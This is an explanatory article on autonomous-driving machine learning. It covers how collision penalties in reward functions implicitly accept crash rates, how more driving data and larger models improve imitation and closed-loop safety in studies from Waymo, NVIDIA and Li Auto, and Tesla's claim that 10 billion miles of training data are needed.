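It also covered only 88% of the distance the human drivers did. The reward has no term for moving forward, and a car stopped well clear of other vehicles loses no points. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without major harm to safety, but a large one made safety worse.

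A car that covers less distance also has fewer chances to crash. If the shortfall in distance was the same in the hardest segments, the combined method would have about 32% fewer failures than MGAIL over the same distance, instead of 38%. The shorter distance would then explain only a small part of the improvement.

Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures from the combined method and 40 from MGAIL. The car was at fault for driving into another vehicle in nearly the same number of each, 7 and 8. But the combined method failed less often in hard segments, so it may still have had fewer of these collisions in total. The clearest improvements were in scrapes along the side of the car, which fell from 16 with MGAIL to 8 with the combined method, and in leaving the road, which fell from 8 to 2. Collisions after entering the wrong lane or merging badly rose from none to 7. The reward had no term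 for traffic rules, so the model could learn them only by imitation.

In 15 more of the combined method's failures, and 6 of MGAIL's, another road user ran into the car. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, as in Gao and colleagues' test, so some of these collisions wouldn't happen on a real road. But replayed traffic can also hide mistakes. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the human driver in, the replayed car slows down again, even if the model pulls out without checking for traffic.

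### How many crashes a penalty accepts

The Waymo experiments don't establish how large a collision penalty ought to be. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a way to work out how many crashes a given penalty implicitly accepts. They compare the total reward G for three outcomes: reaching the destination, crashing halfway there and staying parked. If a fraction p of drives succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying parked have the same average score when

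G_parked = p × G_success + (1 − p) × G_crash

Solving for p gives

p = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash)

At this point there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash. The crash itself adds another half of a drive. For a route of length L, the average distance between collisions is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

One of Knox and colleagues' examples is a 2018 reward function for crossing intersections. It gives one point for getting across, subtracts ten for a collision, and subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. They assume that crossing takes four seconds and covers about 20 metres. A successful crossing then scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1.

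The break-even value of p is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which means about five successful crossings for every crash. At that value, the average distance between collisions is about 110 metres. Although the collision penalty is ten times the reward for success, a car that crashed every 150 metres would still score better under this function than one that never set off.

When staying parked scores zero and the reward for progress is proportional to distance, the formula for the break-even distance simplifies to the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. For example, if a car earns one point for every ten metres and loses 50 for touching another vehicle, it earns 100 points per kilometre, so the break-even distance is half a kilometre.

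US drivers in 2024 travelled about 484,000 kilometres for each vehicle in a police-reported crash. For the break-even distance to be that long, the collision penalty would have to rise from 50 points to about 48 million.

Knox and colleagues applied the test to nine published reward functions, one of them for a racing game. Seven scored a drive that crashed halfway higher than staying parked. In one of these, each metre of progress earned one point, and a crash with maximum damage subtracted 0.00002 points, plus two points for leaving the lane. Under the strictest of the nine, driving scored the same as staying parked at about one collision per kilometre. They estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

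The break-even distance shows how much danger a gain in progress can outweigh in the reward function when safety and progress conflict. It does not predict how often a trained model will crash, because even a small penalty favors avoiding a collision when the model would lose little progress by doing so.

The practical argument for small penalties is that a model crashes constantly at the start of training, so a very large penalty could teach it to stand still. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think developers can avoid it by starting from a model that already drives well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the model improves.

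BC-SAC deals with this problem by relying on imitation to keep the car moving, but this makes the accepted crash frequency harder to calculate. A car parked clear of everything scores zero, the best possible reward, so only the imitation term can lead the car to take risks. The balance between safety and progress therefore depends on λ, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge they had to choose heuristically.

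Knox and colleagues would probably object to the graded penalty too. They argue that a reward should measure outcomes, such as whether the car collides with something, rather than the means to a good outcome, such as keeping a distance. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, 13 rewarded or penalised the means. A model with a penalty for close passes might refuse to squeeze past a parked van to make room for an ambulance. This risk is smaller if developers judge the trained model by a separate measure of outcomes, as Lu and colleagues did with their failure rate.

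One proposed way to set the penalty is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which gives a basis for setting the penalty for a death. Even that penalty would not necessarily make a system as safe as human drivers. If a mile of travel is worth a dollar, the benefit of driving equals the penalty at one death per 11.6 million miles, about eight times the US rate. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that developers still gave reward design too little attention.

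### Collision signals in 2026

By 2026, some teams were applying imitation followed by reinforcement learning to dangerous scenes generated in simulation. Others changed the collision signal. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a collision signal while the car is driving as well as during training.

The model plans by picking half-second movements from a vocabulary of 1,024. Before the car carries out a movement, a separate network called a collision critic estimates the risk that a collision will follow within a short time, such as 2.5 seconds. If the risk is too high, the model proposes another movement, taking into account the ones already rejected. It can do this up to five times.

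The model first learns by imitation and then trains in a world model, where other road users respond to what the car does. The critic learns from simulated collisions, so it needs no recorded crashes either.

A drive without a collision earns a reward of up to one point, depending on progress, and a drive with a collision loses one point. By Knox and colleagues' test, this reward breaks even when half of all drives end in a collision. The trained model collided in fewer than 2% of its test drives with reactive traffic, so actual behaviour can be far from the break-even point.

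In that test, the collision rate was 1.68%, compared with 2.36% for the best competing method. With replayed traffic, the rates were 2.43% and 3.02%. Most of the improvement over imitation alone came from training the model to use its rejected proposals when making a new one. Imitation alone had a collision rate of 2.34%, and ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward lowered it only to 2.21%. Letting that model resample at random whenever the critic flagged a proposal lowered it to 2.09%.

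The result depends heavily on how readily the critic raises an alarm. Guo and colleagues tested three thresholds, with up to five corrections at each step:

| Alarm threshold | Alarms that were correct | Collisions detected | Average warning | Collision rate | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 3.7 seconds | 1.47% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 2.1 seconds | 1.68% | 94.2% |
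| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | 1 second | 2.00% | 94.7% |

At the lowest threshold, the critic detects nearly every collision, but about four in five of its alarms are false and the car loses almost a quarter of its progress. At the highest threshold, it misses most collisions and often detects the rest too late for a correction to help. The choice of threshold trades safety against progress, as the size of a penalty does, but developers can adjust the threshold without retraining the model.

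*DriveVLM-RL* defines danger differently, with a reward that uses a network to score how well an image matches a sentence. The score rises when an overhead view resembles "The road is clear with no car accidents" and falls when it resembles a description of two cars that have collided. If a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, a larger vision-language model describes the danger over several frames, and matching that description lowers the score further.

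The score sets a target speed, and the model gets the highest reward for driving at that speed in the middle of its lane. Like the graded penalty, this lowers the reward for dangerous driving before a collision happens. The score can also distinguish a pedestrian standing on the pavement from one at the same distance who is stepping into the road. These networks only calculate the reward during training, so the car doesn't need them.

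One of the methods compared with DriveVLM-RL had only a yes/no collision penalty. During training it collided in about 8% of attempts, against 19% for DriveVLM-RL, but it drove an average of only 14 metres per attempt, against 1,347 for DriveVLM-RL. The model had learned to stay almost still because it had no reward for progress and no imitation to keep it moving.

Collisions still reduced the score DriveVLM-RL could earn in the run without an explicit collision penalty. In the study's general set-up, an attempt ends as soon as the car hits something, so the model loses the chance to earn up to one point at each later step.

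## What more driving data buys: NVIDIA's 8,192 hours and Waymo's 447,000

Penalties and hand-picked segments get more out of a limited set of recordings. A developer could instead keep the training method the same and record more driving. Several teams have measured how much this helps by training similar models on increasingly large datasets and fitting a scaling law, a curve that predicts how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. In most of these curves, "error" means distance from a human driver's path, and much less is known about how more data affects collisions.

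### A curve with a floor

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained an end-to-end model at NVIDIA on ten datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Each dataset included all of the previous one and was twice as large. The largest covered more than 400,000 kilometres in over ten countries. At US crash rates, a car would average slightly less than one police-reported crash over that distance.

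The model was deliberately simple. In the main experiment it received a single image from a front camera, the car's current speed and acceleration, and a command such as an upcoming turn or lane change. From these it predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. The test recordings came from areas absent from the training recordings. The main measure, an open-loop one, was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. This distance fell from roughly 1.6 metres with 16 hours of training data to 0.91 metres with 8,192 hours.

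Naumann and colleagues tried four kinds of curve, fitting each to the six smallest datasets and checking its predictions for the next two. For the error as a whole they chose

error = floor + b × xᶜ

where x is the number of hours. Because c is negative, the second term shrinks towards zero as x grows, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. On a scale where the largest measured error is 1, fitting all ten datasets gave a floor of 0.543, a b of 1.358 and a c of −0.396.

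With this value of c, each doubling of the data removes 24% of the error above the floor. Going from 16 to 32 hours lowers the total error by about 11%, but going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours lowers it by only about 2%, because by then most of the error is the floor.

At 8,192 hours the second term is 0.038 and the total is 0.581, so even unlimited data would lower the error by only 6.6%. A 1% improvement already uses up 15% of the remaining gap. The paper's estimates of the extra driving needed show how quickly the cost rises:

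| Reduction in error | Share of the remaining gap | Extra hours | Total data, compared with 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | about 4,000 | 1.5 times |
| 3% | 46% | about 29,000 | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 76% | about 273,000 | 34 times |

The rounded parameters above give nearly the same results, with 289,000 hours in the last row. A car driving day and night would need 31 years to record 273,000 hours.

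### Why the forecast is uncertain

Naumann and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it without the two largest datasets. It then predicted that 4,793 hours of driving data would reach an error that took 8,192 hours. For turns, where a different curve fitted best, the prediction was 2,789 hours. For lane changes it was 10,000 hours, which was too high. The estimates in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for this model.

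The floor also depended on how many datasets the curve was fitted to. A curve fitted to the five smallest had no floor, so a developer with 256 hours of driving would have expected every doubling of the data to bring the same percentage improvement. With eight datasets the floor was 0.81 metres, and with all ten it was about 0.85 metres.

Part of the error floor probably comes from the network rather than the data. When Naumann and colleagues replaced the 11-million-parameter part that processes images with one of 24 million, the model needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller model's error at 8,192 hours. That is 63% less data overall, and 78% less for lane changes. The 273,000 hours is how much data one small network would need for a small improvement, and a developer would be better off enlarging the network first.

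The average is also a poor measure of difficult driving, because 91.8% of the data was lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. After 8,192 hours the error was 0.88 metres in lane keeping, 1.54 metres in lane changes and 1.73 metres in turns. Naumann and colleagues did not analyse rare, dangerous situations separately, because that would have required definitions and labels for them.

Other data does not always show a floor. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used 4 million recorded demonstrations from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, each about 27 seconds long, for a total of some 30,000 hours. The open-loop error fell in proportion to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188, with no floor in the formula. Under this law, doubling the data lowers the error by 12%, and halving the error takes 40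 times as much data.

Unlike NVIDIA's model, Zheng and colleagues' model had seven cameras and a laser scanner, and it also learned to map the road and predict the movements of other road users. They fitted the line to only a handful of dataset sizes, so the true relationship may well curve. The literature review in *SimScale* (2025), a study of simulated training data, concludes that going from thousands to millions of recordings improves end-to-end models, but by less and less. This is compatible with both results.

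### Dividing a budget between model size and data

The value of more data depends on the network's size, because a larger network can make better use of the same recordings. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied network size and the amount of data together at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*.

Waymo's researchers used the 5.6 million miles of driving mentioned earlier, which at US rates would include about 19 police-reported crashes. Waymo's safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel of its test cars, drove all 447,000 hours themselves. The researchers took 30-second segments from nearly 6 million drives, did some filtering to remove duplicates and keep the data varied, and cut the segments into 541 million training examples. Each example has five seconds of history and eleven seconds of future. A new one starts every 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring examples mostly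 cover the same driving. Without overlap there would be about 100 million examples.

Like ChauffeurNet, Waymo's model gets the positions of road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights from separate perception software, and does not process camera images itself. It predicts the movements of eight road users at once, usually including the Waymo car, as a sequence of small steps. Training maximises the log-probability the model assigns to the steps the road users actually took.

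The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of examples it sees. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a large model that sees few examples and a small one that sees many. Baniodeh and colleagues looked for the best compromise as follows:

1. Fix an amount of computation.
2. Train models of different sizes, giving each as many examples as the budget allows.
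3. Plot the final error against model size. The smallest models are too limited and the largest have seen too little, so the error is lowest somewhere in between.
4. Repeat this for larger budgets, and measure how the best size and the best number of examples grow.

Waymo's researchers trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on seven computing budgets. The best model size grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples to the budget raised to the power 0.44. Ten times as much computation therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. A developer who doubles the data should make the model about 2.7 times as large to get the full benefit.

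The best models were still about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, and they needed far more examples for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn less common behaviour. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit Liu and Feng's argument about rare events.

The error kept falling as the budget grew, but here too the curve flattened, and a formula with a floor fitted the points much better than one without. One possible reason for the floor is that people are not fully predictable. At a junction one careful driver goes and another waits, and the model cannot predict which will happen, however much data it has. The floor could also come from the limited dataset, the overlapping examples or the simplified description of the scene, all of which a developer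 could improve. Baniodeh and colleagues could not say which explanation was right.

If human unpredictability causes the floor, it doesn't limit safety, because a model can avoid a collision without knowing which of two safe actions the human driver chose.

### A kilometre on the motorway

In NVIDIA's closed-loop test, copying a path more accurately soon stopped improving the driving. Naumann and colleagues let their models drive in a detailed simulator, in two motorway scenarios with little traffic, and measured the average distance the car travelled before leaving the drivable area. This distance increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h.

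From 256 to 8,192 hours, the fitted curve for the open-loop error falls by another 16%. Thirty-two times as much data made the predictions more accurate but didn't keep the car on the road any longer. The team tried altering the training images to reduce the difference between real and simulated pictures, and enlarging the part of the network that plans the path, but neither change helped.

Naumann and colleagues attributed the result partly to covariate shift, which more data from ordinary driving does little to reduce. They suggested adding examples of recovering from mistakes, for instance with DAgger.

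However, the test measured only lane keeping on two stretches of motorway, so we can't tell from it whether more data would have reduced collisions in traffic.

### What Waymo counted as a failure

Baniodeh and colleagues got a more hopeful result in simulated traffic. They first briefly trained each model further to follow a planned route. The models then drove in 30-second scenarios the team had chosen for variety and interest. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and others were learned models that could react.

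Ten times a second, the model proposed 128 plans. A formula chose one close to the others, with an adjustable preference for plans that made more progress, and the car carried out the first tenth of a second of it. The number of failed scenarios fell as the training budget grew, and the results fitted a power law that levels off at a minimum.

A scenario counted as a failure if any of three things happened:

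- the car got much further than the human driver had,
- it covered much less distance than the human driver had, or
- it caused a collision.

Counting lack of progress as a failure keeps a model from succeeding by standing still, but combining these failures with collisions hides how many collisions there were. Suppose a small model fails in 1,000 scenarios, 900 because it makes too little progress and 100 because it collides. If a larger model fails in 600 for lack of progress and 100 for collisions, the total falls by 30% while collisions stay the same. Baniodeh and colleagues gave only the total, so their curve could reflect a large fall in collisions or none.

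The definition also counts some good driving as failure. If the human hesitated at a clear junction and the model did not, the model may have got "much further" than the human without doing anything dangerous. The metric mostly measures how closely the model matches the human driver, which is also what the training rewards.

The team tuned the preference for progress separately for each model so that all of them drove about equally assertively. This makes the comparison fairer, since more assertive and more cautious driving lead to different kinds of failures. They tuned it on the same scenarios they used for the final count, but this is unlikely to explain the trend because they adjusted only one number per model.

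Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, says the closed-loop result suggests "for the first time" that more data and computation can improve real-world performance. But according to the technical report, the range of budgets was too small to establish a power law for closed-loop driving. The test also took place entirely in simulation. And since model size and data grew together, the curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more driving data.

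### Collisions measured separately

Zheng and colleagues had their models drive in 100 scenes reconstructed from real recordings, and scored safety separately from comfort, compliance with traffic rules, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily as the data grew, while compliance with the rules improved unevenly. Safety improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, or roughly 1,500 to 5,300 hours.

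They suggest that a model trained on little data strays so far from a sensible path that any improvement in copying human drivers makes it safer. With more data, the remaining differences from the human path are too small to affect safety in most situations. Further gains would then have to come from situations the model still handles badly, which most new recordings don't include.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, came closer to a scaling law for collisions alone. They trained a behaviour cloning model on between 100 and 80,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset, and fitted separate curves to collisions with vehicles and to departures from the road. For comparison, they trained another model by reinforcement learning on up to 10,000 scenes. These are the rates in scenes that the models had not seen in training:

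| Training scenes | Imitation: collisions | Imitation: left the road | Reinforcement learning: collisions | Reinforcement learning: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 5,000 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | 7.7% | – | – |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.5% | – | – |

Jeon and colleagues estimate that improvement in imitation levels off at about 20,000 scenes, which is 50 hours of recordings, though each scene contains several vehicles to learn from. Collision rates seem to level off even earlier. The rate was 7.3% with both 5,000 and 80,000 scenes, and the dip to 6.0% in between is within the variation between training runs, so the additional 75,000 scenes brought no measurable improvement. The team concluded that scaling laws hold in closed-loop driving. Their fitted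 curves do correlate strongly with the data, but much of that correlation comes from the steep improvement at the beginning.

The reinforcement learning model had slightly fewer parameters than the imitation model, 1.2 million against 1.4 million, and a much lower collision rate, so a network of about this size can collide less often than the imitation model did. However, the reinforcement learning model trained on more driving than the number of scenes suggests, because it drove through them repeatedly for up to a billion simulated steps. The two models also had different designs. Jeon and colleagues add that reinforcement learning models may interact with one another more predictably than people do, which could make their traffic easier to drive in.

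All of these collision rates are far higher than those in real traffic. A collision in 7.3% of nine-second scenes is about one every two minutes. Assuming an average speed of 40 km/h, a US driver has about one police-reported crash every 12,000 hours. The simulator also counts contacts that nobody would report to the police, but that can't account for most of the difference. Even a smooth curve through the simulated results would be little help in predicting how much data a model needs to match human drivers.

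The study also suggests a possible reason more recordings stopped helping. Jeon and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later from the network's internal activity. With more training data, the imitation model became better at ignoring distant vehicles. Before a collision, however, its internal signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, which was usually too late to avoid the crash.

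When the team altered this internal prediction by hand, for instance by correcting a wrong one, the model's planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases, often for the better. This suggests that the model can often plan around a danger once it represents it, and that its weak point is detecting the danger early enough. The evidence is limited because the planned path came from another probe and the model did not drive the altered plans.

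### Why the closed-loop results differ

Baniodeh and colleagues discussed why their closed-loop results agreed with their open-loop results when earlier research had often found a mismatch. They pointed out that earlier studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives, whereas they changed only the scale. This is a fair criticism of many comparisons, but it does not account for the three other studies here, which also kept to one basic design while the data grew:

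| Study | Input | What grew | Closed-loop measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera images | Data | Distance before leaving the road | No gain after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Cameras and laser scanner | Data | Five separate scores | Safety slows after 200,000 demonstrations |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Description of the scene | Data and model size | Collisions and unusual progress combined | Failures keep falling |
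| Jeon and colleagues | Description of the scene | Data | Collisions and leaving the road, separately | Level after about 20,000 scenes |

Camera input can't be the only reason models level off, because the imitation model that Jeon and colleagues trained also levelled off, and it works from positions and maps, as Waymo's does. Camera input may still contribute, since simulated images never look quite real and a model trained on real ones might drive badly in simulation for that reason alone.

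Model size is a more plausible explanation. Waymo's models grew with the data, while Jeon and colleagues kept theirs at 1.4 million parameters, close to the smallest that Waymo tried. A network that small may have been unable to learn more from the extra scenes. Model size explains NVIDIA's result less well, because the larger planning networks reached the same limit of about a kilometre.

The scenarios must partly explain the difference. A few hundred hours may be enough to learn to stay in a motorway lane. Waymo selected its scenarios for variety, so its models had more left to learn. Waymo's procedure may also have made the driving more stable, because choosing a plan close to the other 127 filters out the occasional bad one. NVIDIA's model produced only one path, so it had no alternative if that path was poor.

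The choice of measure is the explanation with the most direct support. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, all five scores came from the same models in the same scenes, so differences in input, size or simulator can't explain why the efficiency and navigation scores kept rising while improvement in safety slowed. Two of Waymo's three kinds of failure concern progress, which is closer to efficiency than to safety, so its total could have kept falling even if collisions had levelled off. To settle the question, Waymo would have to publish separate figures for each kind of failure.

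### Getting more from the same driving

How much a model learns from an hour of driving also depends on what it has to predict. Copying a driver uses only a small part of a recording. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) used large networks already trained on images and text from the internet. In their tests on company data, the path to copy was six points, or twelve numbers, for each view of the road. They argue that this is too little information to train such a large network well, however many recordings there are.

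The remedy is to have the model predict camera images as well as the path. To do this well, it has to learn how other vehicles move and what comes into view when the car turns. In training on up to 70 million frames, this method's advantage over copying alone grew with the size of the dataset. The model can skip the image prediction when it drives, so the method doesn't slow it down.

Li and colleagues measured a collision rate as well as path error, but on only 100 difficult scenarios, so one collision changes the rate by a percentage point. They checked the model's planned paths for collisions instead of letting it drive on. Their training data also contained extra safety-critical events, so we can't tell from the result how well a model would do if trained on the same amount of ordinary driving.

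Video prediction may also let a model learn from the same recordings many times. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), repeated recordings were about as useful as new ones for models that only generate driving video, perhaps because training adds different random noise to the video each time. A curve fitted to smaller models, at most an eighth of the scale, predicted the error of a model with 9 billion parameters to within 3.6%. But the curve predicts video error, and a model that generates better video won't necessarily drive more safely.

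Another source of training data is the behaviour of other road users, which every recording contains a lot of. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on the paths of the traffic around the Waymo car, but not the car's own path, and then tested how well they predicted the car. Ten miles of observed driving improved the predictions about as much as two to three miles of the car's own driving. Observed driving from other sources may be less useful, because the traffic in this study was always near a Waymo car and tended to move as it did.

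Safety drivers make few serious mistakes but pass many people who do, so observed traffic has an advantage for learning about accidents that this exchange rate doesn't capture. The Waymo experiment did not address whether a model can learn to avoid a collision by observing other people's collisions.

A model may also be able to handle an unfamiliar situation by combining familiar ones. Zheng and colleagues removed two kinds of scene from the training data, one of which was steering around an obstacle on a motorway. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model copied human drivers much less accurately in these scenes than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap nearly closed, and the model did better in the motorway scenes than in some familiar ones. Its training data included fast driving and slow steering around obstacles, which was apparently enough. If dangerous situations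 are also made up of familiar parts, a model could learn more about them from ordinary driving than their rarity suggests. But the test was open-loop, and neither kind of scene was an emergency.

Where a model does have a known weakness, a small number of suitable examples can do more than a huge amount of general driving. Zheng and colleagues chose two kinds of scene that their model handled badly. Judging by the labels, one was changing lanes to leave for a side road and the other was joining a main road or motorway from one. They added more examples of each while keeping the training set at 2 million demonstrations:

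| Scene | Examples | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

In the second case, adding 1,926 examples lowered the error by a quarter. If the scene followed the team's general scaling law, a randomly collected dataset would have to grow from 2 million demonstrations to about 9 million to have the same effect. This comparison somewhat understates the value of randomly collected data, which would improve other scenes too. The error is again measured as distance from a human driver's path, not in collisions.

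In the original training set, only one demonstration in about 3,100 showed a car joining a main road in this way. If such examples are equally rare in ordinary driving, a fleet would have to record some 45,000 hours to find 1,926 more, though the model needs less than 15 hours of that driving.

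## Tesla's target of ten billion miles

In January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the American carmaker Tesla, wrote that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed to achieve safe unsupervised self ..." That is about 1,800 times the size of Waymo's 5.6-million-mile dataset. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*, he was replying to an engineer who had argued that rivals could not catch up with Tesla through simulation and limited road testing.

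Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's count of miles driven with FSD passed 10 billion around the start of May 2026, Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD* reported. The count had reached 18.0 billion by late November, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*.

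Tesla owners still have to supervise the self-driving system. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said in October that the first owners' cars could drive unsupervised from about the second quarter of 2027. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026) adds that they could do so only as part of Tesla's taxi network, in areas where its taxis already run. In December, Musk told shareholders that Tesla was "very close" to letting owners sleep during the drive, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026).

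### A number without a derivation

Tesla's older figure was for regulatory approval, not training. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) expected worldwide approval to require "something on the order of 6 billion miles (10 billion km)". Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles* (2022) reported that he called this "probably the right order of magnitude" that year. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) calls the newer figure of 10 billion miles a moved goalpost. That is a little unfair, because the amount of driving needed to satisfy a regulator can differ from the amount needed to train a model.

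Musk gave no calculation for either figure, and none seems to have appeared since. Ten billion is close to the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring a death rate, but they were estimating the driving needed to prove that a system is safe rather than to train it. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) asked whether such a round number had any basis.

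Musk's stated reason was that reality has a "super long tail of complexity", meaning a great many situations that are each very rare. This is a good reason to want a lot of data, but it doesn't determine how much. To calculate that, Tesla would have to estimate how often each kind of dangerous situation occurs, how many examples of it the model needs, and how much learning from one kind helps the model handle another.

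### Which miles count

News reports compared Musk's number with Tesla's FSD counter, which covers only miles driven with the system on. Each car sends Tesla its mileage and driving mode when the driver parks, according to Amar Ujala. The total includes miles from every software version since launch, and from drives in which the driver had to take over. It doesn't show whether Tesla trained on any of these miles.

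Tesla also learns from manual driving. At a company event in 2019, Musk said that the network learns both when Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, is on and when it is off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). Tesla estimates that people manually drive its cars over 30 billion miles a year in the United States alone. If those miles count toward the target, the fleet collects ten billion every four months, and Tesla had passed the target well before Musk set it.

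"Training data" could also mean the driving that Tesla feeds into its models, but that amount must be far less than ten billion miles. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) spoke of refining 500 years of driving, which he said was more than Tesla could ever store. Five hundred years is 4.4 million hours, or about 110 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour, and ten billion miles is about 90 times that.

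### How a fleet selects its examples

Most of what the fleet could upload would be of little use. A random sample is mostly "boring highway driving", as Elluswamy said when explaining how Tesla builds its test sets. Tesla therefore uses triggers, conditions that make a car save a recording. For instance, a car might save the ten seconds around any hard braking.

Tesla described the method in 2021, when it was training a network to detect objects in camera images. Its engineers developed more than 200 triggers over four months, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). Some flagged contradictions, such as when two cameras, or a camera and the radar, detected different things. Others flagged scenes likely to cause trouble, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof.

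The newsletter Dynamically Typed and TechTalks describe a cycle that works roughly as follows:

1. Install the new network in customers' cars in shadow mode, so that it runs silently and has no control over the car.
2. Compare its output with the old network, the radar and what the driver does.
3. Adjust the triggers to collect more recordings like those in which the network was wrong.
4. Label the recordings, using people and large networks that would be too slow to run in a car.
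5. Turn the network's mistakes into tests, add similar examples to the training set, retrain and repeat.

After seven rounds, the dataset held one million ten-second videos, or about 2,800 hours. That is a third of the driving in NVIDIA's largest dataset, even though Tesla could collect video from a fleet of customers' cars.

For its newer end-to-end model, Tesla also uses small networks to search for particular kinds of scene, and compares the model's predictions with what happened. This comparison can reveal dangers that nobody thought to define. For example, if the model predicts that the car will continue at 50 km/h but the driver brakes to a halt, the recording is probably worth reviewing.

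A small, selected share of the data can contain nearly everything the model needs to learn to avoid a given danger. Suppose another vehicle swerves into the car's path once every 100,000 miles. Ten billion miles would include 100,000 such events. At ten seconds each, they would total 278 hours, less than one millionth of the 400 million hours of driving. The earlier Waymo and Li Auto results on selected examples suggest that those 278 hours would be more useful for training than almost any other part of the data.

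But selection misses some useful cases. Comparing the model's choices with the driver's won't flag a child behind a parked van if both the driver and the model fail to detect the child. Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, so it can't show where the model's own small errors would have taken the car. Miles driven with FSD switched on do show this, which is a reason to count them separately.

### The crashes in ten billion miles

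At 2024 US rates, ten billion miles of driving would include about 18,800 police-reported crashes. The number of vehicles that crash is again the better measure for a fleet that records its own driving. By that measure, the fleet's cars would be in about 33,000 police-reported crashes and about 170 fatal ones.

Cars using FSD crash less often than that, at least while somebody supervises them. Tesla reports one "major collision", in which an airbag or another restraint deploys, for every 6.0 million miles with FSD. At that rate, ten billion miles would include about 1,700 major collisions. Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, have one every 2.0 million miles, which comes to nearly 15,000 a year over 30 billion miles.

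A year of manual driving in the United States therefore produces about nine times as many major collisions as ten billion miles with FSD. The FSD counter leaves out most of the material useful for learning from accidents. In his technical talks of 2025 and 2026, Elluswamy did not say how many of these collisions end up in the training data.

### Tesla's crash rate under supervision

The rates above come from Tesla's October 2026 safety report, which covers twelve months in North America. FSD drove 9.48 billion miles in that time and had 1,579 major collisions, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*:

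| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla driven manually, built before 2014 without these features | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

An early 2026 edition of Tesla's safety statistics gave one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, so the rate has improved somewhat. Tesla advertises FSD as nine times safer than a human driver. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that no outside body has audited the figures.

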